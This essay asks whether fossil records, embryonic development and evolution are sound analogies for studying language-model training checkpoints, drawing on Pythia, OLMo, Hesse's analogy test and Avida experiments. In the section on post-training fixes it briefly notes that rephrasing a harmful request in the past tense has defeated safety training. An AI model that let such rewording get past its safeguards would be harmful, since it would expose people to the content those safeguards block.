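# Fossil records, ontogeny and phylogeny as analogies for reading model checkpoints

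## Checkpoints, biological history and what an analogy has to do

Researchers who study how artificial neural networks learn often borrow terms from biology. Some treat the saved states of a partly trained network as a fossil record. Others compare training to the growth of an embryo, or arrange finished models into family trees. Each comparison can suggest conclusions about the network, for instance that a structure that forms early must be fundamental, or that a trait found in many models must be useful. Whether such a conclusion follows depends on which part of biology stands for which part of training, and researchers have matched the two in incompatible ways.

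### Language models and how training changes them

A neural language model is a computer program that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It calculates these probabilities with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

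Adjustment requires a measure of error, which the field calls loss. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where the next word in the training text might be "sugar". The loss on that word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it: about 2.3 if the model gave "sugar" one chance in ten, about 0.7 if it gave one chance in two. The average over many tokens is the loss L for the model's current weights, which together go by the symbol θ. Gradient descent then lowers L a little at a time. For each weight, calculus supplies a slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone grew slightly. The program moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces the loss:

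θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L is the list of all the slopes, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent computes the slopes at each step from a small random batch of text, because using the whole collection would take far too long. Current systems use refinements of this rule. The rule refers only to the error on the current batch, not to a finished design.

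One training run repeats the step many thousands of times. Developers can save a copy of all the weights at a given step, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, though an early one predicts badly. The run's trajectory is the sequence of its checkpoints, or of a measurement taken along them. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained models repeatedly with different seeds to find out how these choices make some runs learn faster or end up better than others.

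Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first and longer stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a vast body of text. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained weights, using example answers or human ratings, to make the model behave as its developer wants. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training on a narrower set of data. Models that share a developer's recipe, data or weights make up a model family. Researchers often use Pythia, a family of openly released models in several sizes, because its checkpoints are public. Sharing a recipe relates models much less closely than sharing weights does, because two sizes of Pythia start from separate random weights, while a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of another model.

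### Four terms and one blowhole

Biologists distinguish three things that people commonly call an animal's history, and whales illustrate all three. Ontogeny is the development of one individual over its lifetime. In a whale embryo, the nostrils first lie near the tip of the snout, as in most mammals, and shift towards the top of the head as the skull grows, forming the blowhole. Phylogeny is the branching history of descent that connects species. Whales belong to the even-toed hoofed mammals, and their closest living relatives are hippopotamuses. The fossil record is the preserved remains that palaeontologists use to reconstruct past life. *Pakicetus*, an early relative of whales that lived about 50 million years ago, had nostrils near the front of its snout. In *Aetiocetus*, from about 25 million years ago, they were roughly halfway back.

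The comparative method tests a hypothesis by comparing traits across related species while allowing for shared ancestry. Suppose a biologist suspects that life in water favours nostrils set far back. About ninety living species of whale, dolphin and porpoise have a blowhole, but they inherited it from a common ancestor, so they count as closer to one case than ninety. The biologist needs further cases from animals whose ancestors moved into the water separately, such as seals and sea cows.

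The embryo and the fossils both show nostrils moving backwards, but the embryo is a single animal growing, while the fossils are many animals, none of which turned into the next. The fossils show a population changing over millions of years of births and deaths. The two series are easy to confuse. A row of checkpoints is also a series in time, and people have read it both as an individual growing and as a population evolving.

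### How the comparison came into machine learning

*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (colah, 2021) is an early statement of the analogy. It is a self-described rough note by Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained network. Olah likens people who look inside networks to early anatomists at their first dissections. Looking at several networks is then something like taxonomy and comparative anatomy, and looking over the course of training is like developmental anatomy. Other entries equate learning with evolution, so Olah compares training to both development and evolution, without trying to reconcile the two. Olah warns readers to take the analogies with a big grain of salt.

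A year later, the biologist Artem Kaznatcheev and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording used the words differently again in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022). The paper starts from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In their analogy, the population of algorithms that researchers publish evolves from year to year. The algorithms vary, inherit traits from earlier papers, and survive at different rates. Training is "development", the process that turns a written description of an algorithm into a working model. The fossil record is the archive of old papers, code and benchmark scores, and it doesn't include checkpoints from a training run.

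Naomi Saphra, who has done most to spread the historical view, at first avoided such comparisons. Her doctoral thesis, *Training dynamics of neural language models*, cites developmental linguistics, the study of how children acquire language, as a model for research on training. But she declines to draw analogies between human and artificial learners, because she makes no claims about cognition. She also points out that researchers can read every weight, activation and gradient while a network is learning, and can intervene directly, which they can't do with children. Her later writing turned to evolutionary biology and also adapted the Dobzhansky line, replacing evolution with the training run.

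Developmental language has since become the more common kind. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares work on finished models to the anatomy of a mature organism and work on training to embryology, and it refers to the "ontogeny" of model behaviour. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) goes further and names body axes inside a network. By November 2026, a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), had given developmental interpretability its own section. The survey states the central claim without biological terms: many properties that are hard to analyse in one fixed checkpoint become understandable through the process that produced them.

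### Saphra's case against ignoring history

The most commonly cited argument for that claim is Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. It opens with the belief, held by Europeans for centuries, that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured by the guest and fed it out of Christian hospitality. We can see that the host is being tricked only when we know how the cuckoo's way of life evolved. Saphra uses "interpretability creationism" to describe the same mistake about networks, in which researchers examine only the final state and explain it with a pleasing story. She calls these explanations just-so stories, after tales such as how the leopard got its spots.

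A tidy pattern in a finished model, such as a neuron that responds only to one kind of input, can have several explanations that look alike at the end of training. The most natural is that the model relies on the pattern. The pattern may also have been useful early in training and then lost its function, as the human tailbone did, or it may be a side effect that never did anything. Or it may have been a precondition for something else, as light sensing was for the complex eye.

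Saphra gives two reasons why switching the neuron off and seeing what breaks may not be enough. Interventions usually reach only certain units and certain kinds of behaviour, so they can miss interactions. They also put the network into states it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to its normal strategy. Both reasons are fair, but they apply equally to interventions on early checkpoints, so they support using training history alongside experiments rather than in place of them.

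The essay's main example is the claim by some researchers that language models represent sentences hierarchically. Their evidence is that words close together in a sentence's syntax tree have similar internal representations. Saphra points out that word frequency alone could also explain this, since words such as "football" and "match" are close in the tree but also appear together very often. Studying the final model doesn't settle the question, but studying its training helps somewhat. Early in training, models encode mostly local information, and they later learn longer-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short familiar phrases. We would expect this of a learner that builds hierarchies, and it is harder to explain by word frequency alone. Saphra concludes only that we can be more confident that *some* language models are hierarchical, which seems about right.

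The practical proposal is that anyone who analyses a property of a finished model should run the same analysis on several earlier checkpoints. Saphra reports that she had to do this in her own work to make sure that clusters of models that behaved differently were not just developing in the same way at different speeds.

The Gradient essay acknowledges two limits to its thesis. First, causal claims need interventions. A biologist studying antibiotic resistance exposes bacteria to antibiotics rather than waiting for exposure to happen naturally. Second, some claims can be established without any history. People knew that eyes see long before they knew how eyes evolved, and a researcher can show from the final weights alone that a neuron activates in the presence of some property.

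Biologists have long criticized evolutionary explanations, too, as just-so stories, and it is as easy to tell such a story about a series of checkpoints as about a single one.

In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapted a line from Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." She said most interpretability researchers study how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. A researcher may find that increasing one neuron's activation makes a model produce more French, but this doesn't explain why the model came to work that way. Saphra thinks the explanation matters for predicting what the model will do later. Her more specific reason for studying training is that a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it, and checkpoints can reveal whether it did. However,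 companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

### Prediction, intervention and design

Saphra is also an author of the fullest recent statement of the position, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe models as snapshots of time-evolving processes. The title refers to film crews who leave problems on set for the editors to repair. Biderman and colleagues see the same habit among AI developers, who find behaviour they dislike in a trained model and patch it in post-training without asking why it arose. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 returned mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI quietly appended words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the outputs without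 removing the model's bias.

Biderman and colleagues ask for three abilities, in rising order of difficulty:

- **Prediction** means forecasting a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and ideally before it starts. Developers can already do this for loss, using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to model size and computing power.
- **Intervention** means noticing that a run is heading somewhere bad and redirecting it, for example by changing the data before the model has memorised sensitive text.
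- **Design** means choosing the properties first and building a procedure that reliably yields them. One of the paper's open problems shows how far off this is. Suppose a developer wants an image model to depict women in each profession as often as labour statistics say they work in it. Matching the training images to those rates is not enough, and no known training method does the job.

The paper acknowledges that none of the three amounts to understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. Its best example of the scientific habit it recommends concerns memorisation. Researchers working on Pythia predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods did.

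The paper also points out that a researcher who averages over random seeds assumes, often without noticing, that the differences between runs are noise, when for some questions those differences are what needs explaining. This applies to every comparison with biology.

Critics can answer that post-training fixes work well enough and that developers under pressure to release can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for quick fixes but reply that they break easily. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has defeated safety training. That is a good argument for wanting a theory of training but weaker evidence that one is within reach, since prediction is routine only for loss. Very little of the argument depends on biology. The paper opens with a thrown tennis ball, whose path follows from its position, velocity and acceleration. Researchers can study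 checkpoints without calling them embryos or fossils, so the biological comparisons are worth making only if they support particular inferences.

### Hesse's test

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to judge such inferences in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) presents it as a table with one column for the familiar system (the source), one for the system in question (the target), and corresponding properties in each row. Shared properties are the positive analogy, known differences are the negative analogy, and properties whose status in the target is still unknown are the neutral analogy. These terms go back to John Maynard Keynes. An argument by analogy takes a property from the neutral group and concludes that the target has it too. That conclusion can be right or wrong. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked for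 hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its neutral analogies proved negative for atoms with more than one electron.

Counting rows does not show how strong an analogical argument is. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but the fact that swans flock is no reason to expect congruent lines to cluster. Hesse therefore looked down the columns as well as across them. She required that the shared properties be causally connected, in the source, to the property being transferred, and that the target lack nothing essential to that connection. Physicists once reasoned about heat as though it were a fluid, and the analogy failed by Hesse's criteria when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

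The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. The philosopher John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* quotes a version of Hesse's rule that comes close to meeting this objection. Under that version, an argument is weak or invalid if the differences "tend causally to prevent" the conclusion. For example, whales and fish both have streamlined bodies and live in water. We can infer that whales, like fish, meet less drag because of their shape, since having lungs doesn't prevent that. But we can't infer that whales have gills, because an animal that breathes air through lungs doesn't need them.

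So the test is to list what the two cases share, how they differ and what is undecided, and then to check whether any difference affects the inference. Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones before the facts are known. Light closely resembled other waves, and physicists had good reason to expect a medium that carried it, until relativity theory made the medium unnecessary. Norton seems right, so the table can show what to check, but only facts about training can show whether a difference matters.

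Trott reports a result that is convenient for testing the analogy. Trott and a co-author studied how Pythia models come to distinguish senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The ability began to appear sharply at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. At the same time, two of the four attention heads (components that draw information from other words in the passage) in one layer of the smallest model began to attend to the helpful word, "marinated" or "friendly". An organ and its function mature together in a growing animal, so by analogy one might infer that these heads produce the ability.

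| | Growing animal | Pythia training run |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | A part and an ability appear together | Attention heads and word-sense ability change together |
| Shared | One cause, such as a hormone, can change many parts at once | One loss drives changes in all the weights |
| Different | Removing an organ affects the animal's later growth | Researchers can disable a head in a copy and leave the run untouched |
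| Undecided | Whether the part produces the ability | Whether the heads produce the ability |

The problem is in the source column. A boy's beard and deeper voice arrive together because hormones cause both, and neither produces the other. Joint timing is weak evidence of function even in animals, so the analogy offers little more than a reason to investigate. The one listed difference helps because it makes the decisive experiment easy. Trott and the co-author disabled the heads at each checkpoint and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads. Early in training, disabling them made no difference, as one would expect before the ability existed. Later, it reduced performance without eliminating it, especially in larger models, where other heads could do some of the same work. The evidence that the heads contribute therefore comes from the experiment rather than the timing.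 The experiment doesn't justify calling them "disambiguation heads", because in the smaller models they performed poorly when the helpful word changed position or part of speech, and may do little more than attend to the previous word.

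## How complete the record of a training run is, compared with fossils

An animal leaves a fossil only if several unlikely things happen. Sediment has to bury the body before scavengers and decay destroy it, and because soft tissue usually rots first, most fossils are shells, bones and teeth. The rock around them then has to survive erosion, heat and pressure, and be exposed somewhere that people look. The rock record itself has gaps, because sediment settles in bursts and long periods may leave none. A series of checkpoints is also an incomplete record, but most of its losses are of different kinds than the fossil analogy suggests, and they limit different conclusions.

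### Dating a species from its fossils

Missing fossils skew dates in predictable directions. The first members of a species are unlikely to have fossilised and been found, so the oldest known fossil is almost always younger than the species. Similarly, the last known fossil is older than the extinction. Coelacanths, a group of lobe-finned fishes, disappear from the known fossil record near the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. Palaeontologists thought they had died out then, until a fishing crew caught a live one in 1938.

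In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that incomplete sampling can make a sudden mass extinction look gradual. For example, many species might live through the time in which ten metres of rock form, then all die out at once at the top. If a species' fossils lie at random heights, n of them divide the ten metres into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The last fossil of a common species with 49 fossils will be about 20 centimetres below the top on average, and that of a rare species with four will be about two metres below. The species therefore seem to disappear one after another, even though they died out together. Palaeontologists can check for this by plotting how common each species is against the position of its last fossil, one of several tests that *Stratigraphic signatures of mass extinctions* applied to drill cores. If the rarest species disappear first, poor sampling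 may explain the apparent gradual decline.

Palaeontologists can also put a limit on how far a species' true origin lies before its first fossil. The standard formula comes from Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical confidence intervals and Bayesian probability estimates*. In the form that *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges* gives, slightly rearranged, it is:

p = 1 − 1/(1 + a)^(n − 1)

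Here n is the number of separate rock layers where the species has been found, p is the confidence level, and a is the extension, as a fraction of the time between the oldest and youngest finds. If we hold the youngest find fixed and suppose that the species began a full extension before its oldest find, the other n − 1 finds could have fallen anywhere in that longer stretch, yet all of them fell in its later part. Each had a chance of 1/(1 + a) of doing so, so the chance that all of them did is 1/(1 + a)^(n − 1). A 95% limit is the extension at which this chance is 5%.

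If a species is found in ten layers spanning five million years, the formula gives a = 0.395, so the species could plausibly have originated up to two million years before its first known fossil. With finds in only two layers, the extension is 19 times the known range, which is close to useless. With 300 layers, it is 1% of the range. The limits are wider when both ends of the range are estimated at once, and *Recent progress in paleontological methods for dating the Tree of Life* gives a figure of nearly 29 times the range for two finds. Living groups are easier because one end of the range is certain. For these groups, *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* (Marshall, 2019) replaces n − 1 with n and measures back from the present, so ten finds allow an origin up to 35% older than the first fossil.

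All these numbers depend on how finds are spread through time. Marshall (1990), in *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges*, lists the method's most important assumptions as randomly distributed fossil layers and even collecting effort. These assumptions often fail. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, warned that if finds thin out towards the end of a range, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true endpoint far less than 95% of the time. For the osteostracans, armoured jawless fishes whose first known fossils are 433 million years old, the 99% limit under constant preservation puts their origin up to 9 million years earlier. *Discriminating signal from noise in the fossil record of early vertebrates* let preservation vary with sea level, which extended the limit to 20 million years.

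### Bracketing an event between two checkpoints

Developers label each checkpoint with its step number, so its date doesn't have to be estimated. If an ability is absent at step 3,000 and present at step 4,000, it appeared between the two. Researchers can establish this by testing both checkpoints directly, with no need for assumptions about random fossil finds. By contrast, a palaeontologist who finds no trace of a species in a layer can't conclude that the species didn't exist yet.

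However, the bracket's accuracy depends on the test. A noisy test can miss a weak ability, and researchers have to choose what score counts as having it. An ability that appears and disappears between two saves leaves no sign in either.

The spacing of checkpoints also limits what anyone can say about the order of two changes and the gap between them. If one ability appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and another between steps 5,000 and 6,000, they appeared 3,000 to 5,000 steps apart. If both appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, their order is unknown, and testing the same checkpoints more carefully won't reveal it.

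Pythia's checkpoints record training unusually well. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that each training step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Every model trained for 143,000 steps, almost 300 billion tokens. The developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. The later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. Each network passed through 143,001 states, so about one in 930 was saved. From step 1 onwards, each checkpoint's step number is at most twice the previous one's, which dates any event to within a factor of two. By step 100,000 the uncertainty falls to 1%.

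The early saves matter because some learning begins before step 1,000. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models preferred correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion weights, the probability of the correct form began to climb by about 100 million tokens, which is around step 48, between the saves at steps 32 and 64. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, added the saves before step 1,000 only when it retrained the models, according to its *Pythia-70M* model card. In the original release, the first save came about 2.1 billion tokens into the run, too late to show the start of this climb.

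To measure meaning, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also tracked how close the internal representations of words were to their final form. In Pythia, these representations began to settle only well after a billion tokens. The intervals for grammar and meaning don't overlap, so we can be sure of their order. We can't be as sure of the order of the attention heads and the word-sense ability in Trott's study, which both changed around step 1,000. The saves on either side are at steps 512 and 2,000, so changes that seem simultaneous could be hundreds of steps apart.

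Researchers can also lose precision by testing only some of the checkpoints. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. Over a trillion tokens, that is about one every 50 billion, although the paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion. In 54 of 76 cases, a compound skill, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then in capitals, appeared no earlier than its components. But that count includes ties, and at this spacing a compound skill could appear well before a component and still tie with it.

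### The wider spacing of OLMo

OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has far longer runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The version with seven billion weights (7B) used about 4.2 million tokens per step, and the 13B and 32B versions used 8.4 million. Checkpoints saved every thousand steps are therefore 4.2 or 8.4 billion tokens apart, two to four times the spacing in Pythia.

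The gaps between published checkpoints can be wider than those between saved ones. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2 saved the 1B version at least every thousand steps but published 267 checkpoints. Its pretraining ended at step 1,907,359, according to the evaluation tables in *How2Everything* (2026), so the published checkpoints average at least 7,000 steps apart, or about 15 billion tokens. That is seven times Pythia's usual gap. It is a smaller share of the run, 0.4% against Pythia's 0.7%, but that is little help to someone studying an event within the first few billion tokens.

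*Olmo 3* (2025) announces the release of all intermediate checkpoints from a run with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. But Shirin Abkenar and colleagues could not see when the model began to learn word forms, because the public checkpoints start too late. Both statements can be true if nobody saved the early states.

All of this is a lot by the standards of the field. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues surveyed other model families and counted the public checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each family. They found 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM, two for OPT, and one each for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

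### What a saved model leaves out

Pythia's record is complete in one respect, because each checkpoint contains every weight and anyone can run it on new text. The palaeontologist's equivalent would be a live animal from each layer of rock. The record may still lack the information needed to continue the run exactly as it went.

Pythia's developers trained it with Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares. These averages, called the optimizer state, help determine the next step, but the standard download contains only the weights. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that the raw training files now include many of the averages. Files sampled from them also include the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator, but coverage and naming are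 inconsistent. According to the page, nobody should claim to have continued a run exactly until a replayed step matches the original, which seems the right standard.

Rerunning training from a save has so far produced only a plausible version of the steps that followed, not the original ones. If it reproduced them exactly, anyone with enough computing power could recover the steps missing between saves. In the blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a researcher restarted the smallest Pythia model from its step-0 save, trained it on the documented data, and compared the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. After two steps, the rerun matched the published weights to six decimal places. After 1,000 steps, the usual distance between saves, similarity had fallen to 0.93. The likely cause is rounding. Computers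 round when they add, so spreading the sums over a different number of processors gives slightly different results, and training amplifies the differences. The drift may be smaller later in a run, when weights change more slowly.

The order of the training data is the part of the record with no counterpart in palaeontology. Pythia's developers publish a tool that reconstructs the exact batch used at each step. If the documentation is right, a researcher can look up which data a network was being trained on when it changed.

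The published record of one Pythia model probably names the wrong training data. EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia twice, once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong statistical evidence that the 2.8B "deduplicated" model had in fact trained on the ordinary Pile. The blogger's reruns of that model also ended closer to the published weights with the ordinary data in every comparison. The margins were tiny, but a control experiment on the 70-million-weight model, whose label nobody doubts, correctly favoured the deduplicated data.

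The blogger also found that some published sets of checkpoints for the ordinary 2.8B model were copies of a single state under different step numbers. Anyone who measured such a set would have concluded that the model learned nothing during training. EleutherAI has been fixing the files. Palaeontologists have mislabelled specimens too, but fossils rarely come with dates that look as exact as step numbers.

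### Restarts and abandoned branches

Large training runs often break down, and developers then restart from an earlier checkpoint. The best-known account is the logbook Meta published in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. According to the accompanying paper, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months. When the loss began to climb out of control, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate.

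Google's report on PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model from the same year, describes about 20 sudden spikes in the loss. Each time, the team restarted from roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The skipped text wasn't bad in itself, because training on the same batches from a different checkpoint produced no spike. (Restarting from a checkpoint can thus serve as an experiment as well as a repair.)

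The stretch of training that a restart discards is not part of the final model's ancestry. If an ability first appeared there and the final model also has it, the final model must have acquired it separately on the retry. Losing the record of the discarded stretch therefore doesn't hinder tracing how the final model developed, as long as the remaining checkpoints are labelled correctly. It does make training in general harder to study, because researchers need records of failures to learn why runs become unstable. The skipped batches also mean that a list of the data in its planned order doesn't match what the model saw.

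Pythia also has abandoned attempts. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the 1B model uses a different number format from the other models because training in the usual format hit a loss spike late in the run that the team couldn't fix. EleutherAI also retrained the whole family to remove inconsistencies, such as three sizes having been trained with batches twice as large as the others'. Keeping the earlier versions public is better practice than most, but it means that "Pythia at step 16,000" can refer to two different networks.

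This kind of selective survival resembles fossil loss more than the spacing of saves does. It is more pronounced in what Kaznatcheev and Kording call a fossil record, the archive of published algorithms on websites such as PapersWithCode. Researchers tend not to publish algorithms that fail, and the first paper to use an idea usually appears some time after someone first tried it. Dates in the archive therefore tend to be later than the inventions themselves, just as the oldest known fossil of a species tends to be younger than the species. Checkpoints from a single run don't have this bias, because the developer chooses most of the save times in advance.

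### One run with several endings

Even without failures, a modern run may not be a single line. OLMo 2 has a short second stage called mid-training, in which the developers lower the learning rate to zero and use a smaller collection of higher-quality text and mathematics. Walsh and colleagues ran this stage for the 7B model three times from the same pretrained weights, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different random order. They then averaged the three results, weight by weight:

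θ(final) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 3

For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged four branches, three of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. Developers later averaged two branches each for Olmo 3 32B and for *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a related model with a different architecture. Developers also merge models with separate histories, but in each of these cases all the branches belong to one published run.

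So no training step produced the final model. It also has no single age, because the 7B model's official total of 4.05 trillion tokens counts all three branches, while any one path from the random starting weights to the average contains only 3.95 trillion. A series of fossils, as palaeontologists normally read it, contains nothing comparable, because an animal doesn't form by averaging three others.

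A lot can happen in this stage. *How2Everything* scores models on writing instructions for everyday tasks, and OLMo 2 7B went from 10.4 at the end of pretraining to 22.3 after mid-training. It had gained only about two points over the last half of pretraining, which was about two trillion tokens. An ability that is missing before the split and present in the average may have arisen in one branch or in all of them, or may only have become strong enough to measure after averaging. To find out, a researcher has to test the branches separately. The three endpoints are public for the 1B and 7B models, and they differ enough that Kuditipudi and colleagues could often identify which one had produced a text from only 640 tokens of it.

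### What the final weights reveal about the past

For most commercial models, outsiders have no checkpoints from during training, and for many they don't have the final weights either. Where the final weights are public, outsiders can still infer some of the training history from them.

Kuditipudi and colleagues compare a trained model to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which the erased writing still shows. They measured the probability that a finished model gave to passages from its training data, and found that passages from later in training tended to score higher, with a correlation between 0.001 and 0.1. That is far too weak to date any single passage, but the pattern is unmistakable over as many as a million passages. The order of an early OLMo model's first full pass through its data was still detectable after it had trained on another 544 billion tokens. In a later version, the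 trace was weaker but still detectable after 2.3 trillion more tokens.

The test can check whether a model followed a known training order, which is how it exposed the mislabelled Pythia model. It can't reconstruct an unknown order from the weights.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, came closer to reading the order directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, in six stages, each on facts about a different set of famous people. They replaced the names with made-up ones so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They asked the finished model about these people and recorded its activations, the numbers that its units compute while processing text. When they averaged the activations for each stage, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell people in the first stage from people in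 the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it had not been trained on.

The position on this line mostly reflects how recently the model last saw the data. When the researchers trained on an old stage again, its average moved to the "most recent" end, and sometimes the order of the stages next to it reversed. More training on a stage also made it look more recent. Geologists have a similar problem with reworked fossils, which erode out of old rock and settle in younger sediment. But recency doesn't explain everything, because after the model made 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier could still tell the first and last stages apart with 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The method needs examples with known dates to train the classifier, and six separate stages of fine-tuning are much simpler than pretraining on trillions of tokens of shuffled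 text.

Other work recovers what a model trained on but not when. *WARP* (2026) estimates the share of training data that came from each subject area, with an average error of 0.046 for the language model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning and selects texts that would move the weights in the observed direction. The selected texts can train another model well even when none of them was in the real fine-tuning set. Different data can evidently produce similar results, so the method is useful for imitating a model but unreliable for finding out what it was trained on.

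Some events may leave no usable trace. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, repeatedly reset the least active units in some small networks, then tested how copies of the networks responded to a new task. The difference was obvious directly after a reset. They could not detect it after another 100 or 200 training steps, but a small difference appeared at 300 steps that they could not explain.

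The main question was whether a recorded history helps to predict what a network will learn next. In principle, it shouldn't add anything to a perfect reading of the present, because the next step depends only on the current weights, the optimizer state and the coming data. But nobody reads the present perfectly, so the record might still help. In the main experiment, however, predictions that used the history were 21% worse than predictions from the current network alone, though with only six test histories the uncertainty ran from 92% worse to 8% better. In a separate set of 1,560 runs, the history did help to forecast a run's final error after 12 of up to 240 passes through the data. After 48 passes, forecasts from the history were no better than assuming that the current error would stay the same.

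## Whether a training run resembles development or evolution

Checkpoints record a training run far better than rocks record the history of a species, and each one comes directly from the one before. These facts suggest an argument for reading training as development:

1. A training run is a single lineage. It doesn't split the way one species splits into many.
2. The record of that lineage is nearly complete.
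3. So the run's trajectory is closer to one individual's growth (ontogeny) than to branching descent (phylogeny).

It is roughly true that a training run follows a single line and that its checkpoints record it in full, although averaged branches complicate the first claim and missing early checkpoints complicate the second. A training run may also resemble development more than evolution. But that doesn't follow from the two claims, because evolution can also follow a single line that somebody has recorded in full.

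### Evolution without missing links

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, recorded such a line in Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors. Each program, or digital organism, has a genome built from 26 possible kinds of instruction. Every population began as 3,600 identical organisms, each with 50 instructions that let it reproduce but do nothing else useful.

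The organisms competed for processor time. One that could carry out a logical operation on strings of 32 bits ran faster, so it copied itself sooner. Each new organism replaced a neighbour or its own parent, which kept the population at 3,600. The researchers rewarded nine operations. The simplest doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. Only one of the 26 instructions performs logic, and to perform EQU an organism has to use it at least five times in coordination with other instructions.

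Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations for about 16,000 generations each, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of another 50 populations, even though these produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). They also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler operations went unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of these, including at least one under every set of rules. EQU evidently had to build on some simpler operations, but no particular one was necessary.

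For one population, the researchers traced the ancestry of the organism that was most common at the end. A digital organism has only one parent, so its ancestry is a single line. Over many thousands of generations, offspring in this line differed from their parents 344 times, and EQU appeared at the 111th of these steps. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Step 110, just before EQU appeared, destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost the ability, so the harmful mutation had been necessary.

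This line satisfies both premises better than any published training run, but it is a record of evolution. Its members were different organisms that lived among thousands of competitors, most of which had no descendants by the end. It looks like a single line only because the researchers traced it back from a survivor. Any organism that reproduces without mating has a single line of ancestors, so the first premise can't distinguish evolution from growth.

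The completeness of a record can't distinguish development from evolution either, because it depends on who was keeping records. According to *Digital Evolution*, Lenski had too much data on evolution and admitted that this was a strange complaint for an evolutionary biologist. Development can also be poorly recorded, as with trilobites, whose growth palaeontologists have to work out from scattered shells that the animals shed.

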